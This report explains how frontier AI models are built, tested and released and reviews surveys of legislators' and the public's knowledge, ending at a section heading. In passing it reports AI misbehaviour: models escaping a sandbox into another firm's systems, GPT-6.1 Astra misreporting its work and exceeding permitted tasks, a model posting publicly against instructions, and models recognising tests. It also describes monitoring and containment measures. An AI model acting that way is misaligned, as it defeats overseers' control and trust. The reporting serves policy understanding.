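# Legislators' understanding of how frontier AI developers build, test and release models

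## How frontier AI models are built, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly work as agents, which pursue a goal set by a person over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Legislators in the United States, Britain and elsewhere are writing rules for these companies. Each rule has to apply at some point in the process, such as the start of a large training run, a test, the first use by staff or the launch, so the order of these steps matters to the people drafting it.

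Developers follow broadly the same order, though the details differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards. This is OpenAI's description of its own procedure, much of which responds to an incident four months earlier, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

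### Data, computing power and pre-training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the function are called parameters, or weights, and a frontier model has many billions of them. Before training, these numbers are random, so the output is meaningless.

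To train a model, a developer needs data and computing power. Its staff gather material such as text, code and images from the web, books and licensed collections, remove duplicates and junk, and choose the mix. The company also builds or rents data centres full of specialised chips. The first and largest training stage is pre-training. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Training lowers the average error over trillions of tokens.

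During training, the model picks up regularities in grammar and chemistry because they help it to predict, without engineers writing rules for them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, similarly describes training as an optimisation problem in which software learns the relation between inputs and outputs "without being explicitly programmed".

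By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Compute thresholds in law refer to this kind of total. The developer can calculate it before training starts, but has no comparable formula for what the finished model will be able to do.

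The company's leadership decides whether to start pre-training, which is largely a decision to spend money. The training plans, data inventories and logs are internal documents. When pre-training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and the result is called a base model. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, by the psychologist Lin (2026), points out that the model does not go on learning from the people who later use it. It learns more only if the developer trains it again.

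### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into something people can use, and it takes several forms. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers also have the model attempt graded tasks many times, such as programming problems that a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to a high score.

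Lin explains that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not add a separate safety filter on top of a neutral machine, as people sometimes imagine. Actual filters are part of the product around the model, along with the developer's standing instructions, the user interface, tools and often a search system. The product can also feed the results of the model's actions back to it, so that a text predictor can carry out a long task. Two products with the same base model can therefore behave quite differently.

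The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, finds that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. More computing power in pre-training still helps, but a model's abilities can still change after this run, the biggest and most expensive, is over.

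### Stopping a training run

Until recently, most discussion of safeguards concerned the finished product. Developers must now also decide on safeguards for training, because a model that is learning to use tools can do damage while it learns. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment (the model reliably behaving as its developers intend) to prevent harm during training, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (restricted environments that limit what a program can access), and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

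The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes a central system at OpenAI that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a stop function, which matters because the company runs many experiments at once.

People still have to order a pause or set the rules under which software orders one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules that month, staff who received an alert about a likely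 breach of a critical security boundary had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

The document for this step is still being developed. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November it was listing safety cases among its new processes.

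### Evaluation and red-teaming

An evaluation is a structured test. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it admits in its report that it failed at a task. A benchmark is a standard set of such tests used to compare models. Red-teaming is less scripted. The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a one-page sheet for new members of Congress, defines it as testing a model with "challenging or adversarial inputs" to find its vulnerabilities. In practice, a person or another model repeatedly tries to get the system to do something forbidden.

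Dangerous abilities are hard to test for because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to do so. Evaluators therefore often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual guardrails, and give the model good tools and repeated attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the research organisation METR, lists this effort to avoid underestimating a model among the features that the policies share. It also lists set times for tests, such as during training, before deployment and after it, and conditions under which the company would halt development. The policies still differ in approach.

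These policies, called safety frameworks, are written commitments about which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the idea after leading companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023. Companies were to assess risks, set thresholds in advance, tie specific measures to each threshold, and be ready to pause if those measures were not in place. The paper described model evaluations and red-teaming as ways to inform decisions about training, security and deployment, much as developers describe them now.

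OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two main thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in a risk area, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

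At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of them belong to OpenAI or to the foundation whose board supplies the committee. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company considers test scores along with outside research, consultation with experts and experience with models already in use. OpenAI says in the same document that its method for assessing harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

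### Staff use before release

Developers usually give a new model to their employees before releasing it to customers, a practice called internal deployment. Staff use the model for real work and find failures that a test designer would not have thought of. Developers also want the model's help with that work. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The same article describes the worry that a flawed model in such a position could quietly spoil the experiments or code on which its successors depend.

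OpenAI keeps a model in a sandbox during research. Once staff begin using it, 日本時事新聞 reports, it can access the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before staff can use it, the model has to go through tests of alignment and of monitorability, which means how easily a monitor can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI then installs the public version's filters, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and monitors everything the model produces.

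The safety review is the document that allows a model to cross this line. It is less clear how high in the company each decision goes. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, wording that does not commit it to doing so every time.

### The release decision

For a public launch, OpenAI runs a wider set of evaluations, including automated attacks on the model, and looks again at the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using it. It publishes the main results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

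In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the access too narrow. The assessors examine and report, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions.

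A developer can decide not to release a model after testing it. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI kept the base model for later members of the GPT-6 family, so it only had to redo the post-training. The episode is decent evidence that a review can stop a product with a launch date. But OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and set the standard for passing, and a different company with the same results might have released the model.

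### Release, open weights and monitoring

Most frontier models from the large American developers stay on the developers' own servers, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. A developer can therefore release a model to a small group first and widen access as evidence comes in. It can also tighten a filter quickly, withdraw the model, or vary access according to how much it trusts the user. OpenAI, for example, reserves its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities for vetted specialists, through programmes named Daybreak and Rosalind.

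Monitoring then continues for as long as the model is in use. Some filters block dangerous requests immediately, while slower investigations by AI agents and people working together can connect activity across several accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's investigators look for people who seek help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for attempts at distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its outputs. They also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Their findings feed into the next round of risk assessment. Developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring because each layer will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this approach "defence-in-depth" in a November update.

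Releasing a model with open weights removes most of those layers. The developer publishes the model's parameters, usually with a licence and a description of the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Researchers can study the model closely, and small firms can adapt it without asking permission. But users can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with their copies. The developer again decides which kind of release to use.

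### Seven facts that bear on legislation

1. Developers train a model's behaviour; they do not write it line by line. OpenAI could not cure GPT-6.1 Astra's deception by deleting a faulty instruction, so it planned more reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

2. Developers discover some abilities only by testing. In early August 2026 OpenAI could say only that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it needed further evaluations before it confirmed this on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

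3. A passed test does not prove that a model is safe. One OpenAI model was already in staff use when it posted to public GitHub pages against its instructions, and the company, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warned of "failures that evaluations miss".

4. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this has become more common. During one evaluation in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it thought the tester was testing it.

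5. Staff use often precedes release. An OpenAI model that made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics was, as Transformer reports, an internal model to which the public never had access.

6. The developer usually makes the release decision. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices to make biological weapons, and they chose to release them with additional safeguards.

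7. Nobody can recall published weights. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only; within about a week somebody had posted them online, and copies have circulated ever since.

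## What legislators know about AI development

There is no good measure of how many legislators know these seven facts. Since 2021, pollsters and academics have surveyed state legislators, local officials, British MPs and congressional aides about AI, but they have mostly asked whether respondents feel informed about AI, whether they use it, or what they think governments should do about it. The answers don't show whether respondents know how a developer trains, tests and releases a model. An aide who uses a chatbot every day and has firm views on regulation may not know that the developer's employees have been working with a newer model for weeks.

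### Feeling informed

The best sample comes from local government. Hatz and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 American local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, using random samples from CivicPulse, an organisation that polls people in local government. They asked the same questions both times. They found that 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed, which leaves just under a fifth who chose neither. (The paper's main text puts the first figure at 54%. With around 500 replies per survey, random sampling alone gives a margin of about 4 points, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

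This is decent evidence that many local officials felt unprepared to deal with AI three years ago, but weaker evidence about the people who write laws for frontier developers. A council member deciding whether the police should buy facial recognition software needs to know about the product and its supplier, but doesn't need to know what pre-training is. The officials were also assessing their own competence. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask where policymakers feel least informed, "such as the technical aspects of AI", and track how their competence changes.

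British MPs gave a more pessimistic answer to a similar question. Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy, commissioned YouGov to survey 108 MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it, so at least a fifth were optimistic without feeling they understood its implications. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, reports from the same survey that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI and 69% thought they did not. The share who were confident was almost the same among Conservative and Labour MPs.

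These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because about half the MPs elected in July 2024 were new. The question about implications is also only loosely related to development practices. An MP could understand well how AI might affect employment in her constituency without ever having heard of a system card.

Members of Congress have also rated themselves, though less formally. In spring 2023, reporters asked several of them to grade their understanding of AI from one to ten, according to Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Senator Cynthia Lummis said about 1.5. Rep. Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books on AI, said five. So did Rep. Ted Lieu, who studied computer science and added, "There's a lot I don't know." Rep. Mark Takano said five or six, and Rep. Nancy Mace said eight or nine.

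Lieu's five and Mace's eight or nine may not be comparable. Someone with technical training can list more things he has not learned and may rate himself lower as a result, while someone who has just read a good introduction may feel she has covered the subject. Nobody tested the members, so there is no way to tell whose rating was most accurate. The larger surveys have the same problem. If the share of officials who feel informed rises from 30% to 50%, they may have learned more or may have become used to hearing about AI.

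### Guesses by colleagues and outsiders

Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in computer science, told a Washington conference in 2026 that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members, or about 6%, were paying serious attention to AI policy. According to MeriTalk, he said that the others are serious people too, but that "they're not coming from technical backgrounds".

Beyer called this a guess, and it concerns attention to policy rather than knowledge of how developers work. A member could follow every AI bill in Congress without knowing who decides whether a model is ready for release, and someone who knows that from a previous career might have no time for AI bills. Beyer can judge his colleagues' interest better than most people, but he has presumably spent more time with the members who come to discuss AI than with the 400 or so who do not.

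People who advise legislators' aides describe them as little better informed than their bosses. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". He says aides come to him with no instructions except that their boss wants to do something on AI. The article, published in June 2026, counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures that year, so there is demand for the knowledge. Hammond's foundation also trains congressional staff in AI policy, so he will mostly meet aides who need help, and he has a professional stake in the gap.

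In Britain, the consultancy Teneo surveyed people who work in technology. Hale reports in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* that many of them were sceptical about politicians' understanding of AI. They may be right, but most of them presumably know MPs from the news, where politicians rarely get to explain what they know about model evaluations. The pollster Yonder also surveyed 102 MPs for Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). Teneo describes that part as a survey of policymakers' attitudes, so it didn't test their knowledge either.

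### Using AI tools

Legislators and their staff use AI. In summer 2026 an aide to Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. Luna responded that "most staff use it," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper found lawmakers and aides using AI to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments.

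Penta Group, a consultancy, ran the largest survey of this kind, questioning 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common purpose was background research on policy (42%), followed by writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). More Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%) used it daily, and 13% of Democrats avoided it altogether, compared with 5% of Republicans. Axios gives no separate figures for members of Congress, who can only be a small part of the sample.

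Individuals vary widely around these averages. In a piece for the think tank AEI, an instructor from the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices to use AI, says that some staff are very comfortable with the tools and others have never used them. British MPs disagree about whether to use them at all. A supporter of a pilot scheme for MPs told PoliticsHome that AI could help with simple tasks such as summarising briefings, but worried that some MPs and staff might not be equipped to use it safely.

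The partisan gap in use could start to shape how lawmakers understand the technology, as Axios suggests, but daily use teaches people about the finished product. A regular user learns that chatbots make things up, that they refuse some requests and that the wording of a request matters. The user does not see the training run, the evaluations or the months of staff use. Some of what the user does see may even be misleading. For instance, a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation can give the false impression that the model learns from its customers.

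In 2026, 27% of the policymakers Penta surveyed said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. Some will presumably ask a chatbot how AI companies test their models. The answer will come from a product of one of those companies, and it may well be out of date because developers have changed their procedures several times in the past year.

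### Holding opinions

Surveys of state legislators have mostly collected opinions. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a short online survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could also respond, so the usual description of the sample as "129 legislators" is a slight simplification. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, took part.

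The survey also predates ChatGPT by almost a year. Its introduction explained AI with examples such as spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of what people will buy online. The 96% of respondents who said that AI needed careful management were probably thinking of uses like these, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on frontier models.

The questionnaire included one question on what the article calls prior AI knowledge: "How much have you heard about artificial intelligence (AI) before today?" The four possible answers ranged from "nothing at all" to "a lot". The article and its appendices include the question but not the responses. Those responses would only measure exposure, since a person can hear a lot about AI without learning how it is made. Other questions covered how involved respondents had been in AI policy, for example by sitting on a task force or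 voting on a bill.

The article does report legislators' opinions. Given a choice of two statements, 73% of respondents said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would not be too difficult to address. On timing, 65% wanted to start regulating at once, rather than saying it was too soon because "we don't know enough about it yet". This second question touches on knowledge, but it combines a lack of knowledge with a policy conclusion. Neither answer fit a legislator who thought that nobody knew enough and that this was a good reason to regulate quickly.

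Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support formal regulation (67% versus 38%), and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise. These party figures are imprecise because the sample of 129 included only about 43 Democrats. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 43 people has a margin of error of up to 15 points.

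The small number of respondents is a bigger problem in the most recent state poll. The Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a recurring anonymous survey of the Ohio General Assembly, included six questions about AI on 2 March 2026, and 40 members replied. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most of them used AI in their legislative work. 38% were undecided on whether the government should use it more in its own operations, and 39% were undecided about students using it for schoolwork. Only 3% thought people should avoid AI. None of the results that Axios reports is about how developers build or test models.

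The Assembly has 132 members. If the 40 had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half would be

1.96 × √(0.25 / 40) × √((132 − 40) / (132 − 1)) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. The first square root is the usual standard error for a sample of 40. The second makes the margin smaller, because 40 people are a large part of a group of 132. On that basis the true share of members who were undecided about government use could lie anywhere between 25% and 51%.

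But the 40 members chose to answer, so they were not a random sample, and the formula takes no account of how they might differ from the rest. Members who like AI may have been keener to reply to a poll about it. About 15 of the 40 were undecided. The undecided share of the whole Assembly could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 92 members who did not reply were undecided, to 81%, if all of them were. The true share is very probably far from both extremes, but the poll alone cannot narrow the range.

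The party breakdown is based on even fewer people. Axios reports that 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% wanted state regulation, 24% were undecided and 8% opposed any regulation. These percentages exactly fit a split of the 40 replies into 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is probably 11 people.

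In a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57% of responding congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted federal rules only, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series on a website for congressional staff. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) repeated the result in February and put the total number of congressional aides at 12,000, with an average age of 27. Neither source gives the number of respondents. In another Capitol Pulse survey that HillFaith covered, 77% of aides to Republicans and 96% of aides to Democrats said government, rather than private industry, should come first in regulating AI.

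Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April poll of staff, found that 11% thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. Aides are well placed to make that forecast, but it reflects their knowledge of Congress, and they could get it right without knowing anything about AI.

### The seven facts and the questions asked

None of these surveys reports a score on a factual question about how developers work. A few questions are closely related to one of the seven facts, as the table shows.

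| Fact | Closest question to policymakers |
|---|---|
| Developers train a model's behaviour and do not write it line by line | Jacobson and colleagues told respondents that AI can act without explicit human instructions, then asked how much they had heard about AI |
| Developers discover some abilities only by testing | None |
| A passed test does not prove that a model is safe | Jacobson and colleagues asked whether companies should have to carry out risk assessments; 45% said yes |
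| Models can sometimes tell a test from real use | None |
| Staff use often precedes release | The Ohio poll and Penta Group asked policymakers about their own use of AI |
| The developer usually makes the release decision | Jacobson and colleagues asked whether companies should be free to regulate themselves |
| Nobody can recall published weights | None |

Legislators can give the same answer to the question about risk assessments for different reasons. One might support a testing requirement because she believes that a model that passes is safe. Another might support it because a failed test is useful to know about, while expecting little reassurance from a pass. The two would disagree when a developer presented clean results and asked for permission to release its model.

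Legislators' questions suggest that they think more about what AI does than about how companies develop it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable in April at which members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about fake pornographic images of real people. One member, Rep. John McGuire, feared that a model might stand in the way of lethal military action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. His fear relates to the first fact in the table, since a model's inclination to refuse comes largely from its training. But a few remarks at one meeting are weak evidence of what members know, because people tend to ask about what worries them and may leave out what they already understand.

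A proper test would be fairly easy to write. It could ask, for example, whether a company that has published a model's weights can later withdraw every copy, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the answers. Researchers would have to allow for guessing. Suppose that 60% of legislators answer correctly and nobody chooses "don't know". If a share *k* know the answer and the others guess "yes" or "no" at random, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.6, so *k* is only 20%. The survey could also ask legislators how well informed they feel, to see whether the confident ones score higher.

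Getting legislators to take the test would be much harder. Only 2% of offices replied to Jacobson and colleagues, even though they promised a survey of three to five minutes with no right or wrong answers. A politician has little to gain from an exam and might fear that the result would leak. Aides might fill it in for a member or look up the answers, and many would now use a chatbot to do so.

### Reasons to expect more knowledge

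Without a test of what legislators know, it would be wrong to conclude that they are ignorant, and some clearly are not. Rep. Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles. He also studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology and founded a video game company, and colleagues often go to him with questions about AI. He was already a member of Congress when Rep. Jared Moskowitz said, in the 2023 interviews for Fox News, that he did not think anyone there was an expert on AI.

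Obernolte has a more generous view of the other members than Beyer. In a 2024 Associated Press report carried by TRT World, he said he was "very pleasantly impressed" by how seriously both parties were taking their duty to understand AI. He was not surprised, since legislators regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, medical and scientific matters, and the rules of Medicaid and Medicare, the American public health insurance programmes, are at least as complicated as computers. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist quoted in the same report, points out that Congress has also had to deal with nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

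This argument has considerable merit. A legislator can regulate the people who train models without being able to train one herself, just as she can vote on hospital funding without being able to perform surgery. The seven facts fit on a page and would take an afternoon at most to learn, much less time than the rules of Medicaid.

The comparison with Medicaid is weaker in other respects. Congress wrote the law behind Medicaid, government agencies publish the detailed rules, and some committee staff have worked on them for years. Frontier developers write their own procedures and keep many of the details to themselves. These procedures can also change within months, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026. A degree in AI helps a member follow such changes, but the member still has to find out what a particular company did last month.

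Legislators may not handle even familiar subjects as well as they would like. Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reports that only 6% of senior congressional staff in a Congressional Management Foundation survey were "very satisfied" that members had enough time and resources to understand and debate policy. The survey is several years old and was not about AI, and some of the other staff may still have been fairly satisfied. But if members are short of time for familiar subjects, they probably have less for a new one like AI.

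State legislatures offer some evidence of how legislators handle technical questions. In one case study, Jacobson and colleagues examine a 2019 Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Chaney, complained that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". An early version required proof that the tools were free from bias. After arguments about whether bias was a real problem and whether anyone could prove its absence, the legislators dropped this requirement but kept the one that the tools be open to public inspection. The amended bill passed unanimously.

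Chaney had identified a real technical problem, and his colleagues had good reason to doubt that anyone could certify a tool as free from bias. The trade association for bail insurers, whose business the tools threatened, took a central part in drafting and amending the bill. The remedy suited the technology, because many risk assessment tools add up a short list of factors, such as age and previous arrests, and an outsider who can see the formula can check how much each factor counts. In a frontier model, a single parameter seldom has a meaning that anyone can name. A legislator who followed the Idaho example and demanded that a developer open its model to inspection would get an enormous file of numbers, and would still need to test the model to find out how it behaves.

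## What the public knows about AI development

Unlike legislators, members of the public have taken a short factual test about chatbots. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults four multiple-choice questions. Searchlight's published analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but the institute also released the full dataset. Mishra (2026) used it in *How do people think AI works?* to calculate how many people chose each answer.

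### Four questions about chatbots

| Subject of the question | Best answer | Main other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How AI systems learn to write | They read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
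| What happens when a chatbot replies | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a script: 21%; a person writes the answer: 6% |
| What "hallucination" means | The system makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

The question about learning to write concerns one of the seven facts, that developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it line by line. A third of adults believed that programmers had written the rules. The 23% who thought people had typed in the answers were somewhat closer, because developers do use example answers in post-training. But by then the model has already learned to write, from far more text than anyone could type in for the purpose.

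Graduates and frequent AI users were more likely to choose the best answer to this question. The youngest adults did best, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. That makes it hard to guess how members of Congress would do, since most are graduates and most are over 50.

Only 28% chose the best answer on what happens when a chatbot replies. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know, and someone with no idea had a one in four chance of being right. With a margin of error of 3.2 points, 28% is statistically indistinguishable from blind guessing. (A simple random sample of 2,301 would have a margin of about 2 points. The larger figure makes the survey about as precise as a random sample of 940.)

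But people did not guess blindly. If they had, each wrong answer would also have drawn about 25%, whereas 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the person writing in the background. The popularity of the database answer is therefore the firmer result. Lin cites user research that similarly found people confuse generating text with searching for it.

Regular users answered almost exactly as adults in general did, with 27% choosing the best answer and 44% choosing the database. Policymakers' frequent use of AI is therefore weak evidence that they know how it works.

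The question behind the last result seems to have tested vocabulary, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public does not know AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the term "hallucination", and could reasonably guess that it means creating images in the mind. AI users (49%) were no more likely than non-users (52%) to know the word.

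### The answer key

The survey's best answer about chatbot replies is open to dispute. Lin lists the claim that language models are "just next-token predictors" first among six misconceptions, so a well-informed respondent might have hesitated before choosing that answer.

Lin agrees that a chatbot builds its reply by predicting one token at a time. The misconception is that this fully describes what the system is or can do.

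"Guessing" also conflates two steps. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and then a decoding policy, a rule that the developer can change, picks one. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 6%, a policy that always picks the most likely token will write "Paris" every time. A policy that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write "Lyon" about 6% of the time. The same model can therefore seem more erratic in one product than in another.

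Most people would take the survey's phrase "patterns it learned" to mean patterns in text. But after post-training, the most likely next token may be quite different from what would come next on a typical web page.

Calling a language model a next-token predictor also leaves out the rest of the product. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin notes that the databases changed the system without changing the predictor. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 were also next-token predictors, and anyone who took the phrase to mean that they could only produce text would have underestimated them.

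Some of the wrong answers also contain a little truth. Many chatbots now search the web, and in one test that Lin describes, adding retrieved material to the prompt improved the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 33% to 49%. The model still composes the reply, so "looking up the exact answer" remains wrong. Models can reproduce famous passages word for word, but most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. Something like a script does operate in the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

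The scoring is still fair, because the other three options describe the usual process less accurately. But a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. Lin points out that researchers and policymakers, like the general public, can hold informal theories of this kind alongside technical knowledge. A legislator could answer correctly and still misjudge what a model connected to a command line can do.

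### What people have in mind when they think of AI

The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including the film *The Terminator*, and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. The most common answer was a finished product, although the question asked for a technology and so gave people little reason to mention training or testing.

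People also count different things as AI. In the same survey, 66% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only about 49% used chatbots at all, so at least 17% must have been thinking of something else, perhaps a search engine or a smart speaker. Respondents may likewise have different kinds of AI in mind when a poll question mentions "AI companies" or "AI regulation" without specifying which kind.

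Public awareness of AI has risen a great deal. The share of adults who had heard or read a lot about it went from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and, after Pew slightly changed the question, 48% in 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44%. Like state legislators' answers about how much they had heard, these figures measure exposure rather than knowledge. Nobody has repeated Searchlight's questions year by year, so there is no way to tell whether knowledge has risen too.

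Pew also found that 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, which is nearly four in ten of those who use them. This confidence would be a poor guide to who understands AI development practices.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

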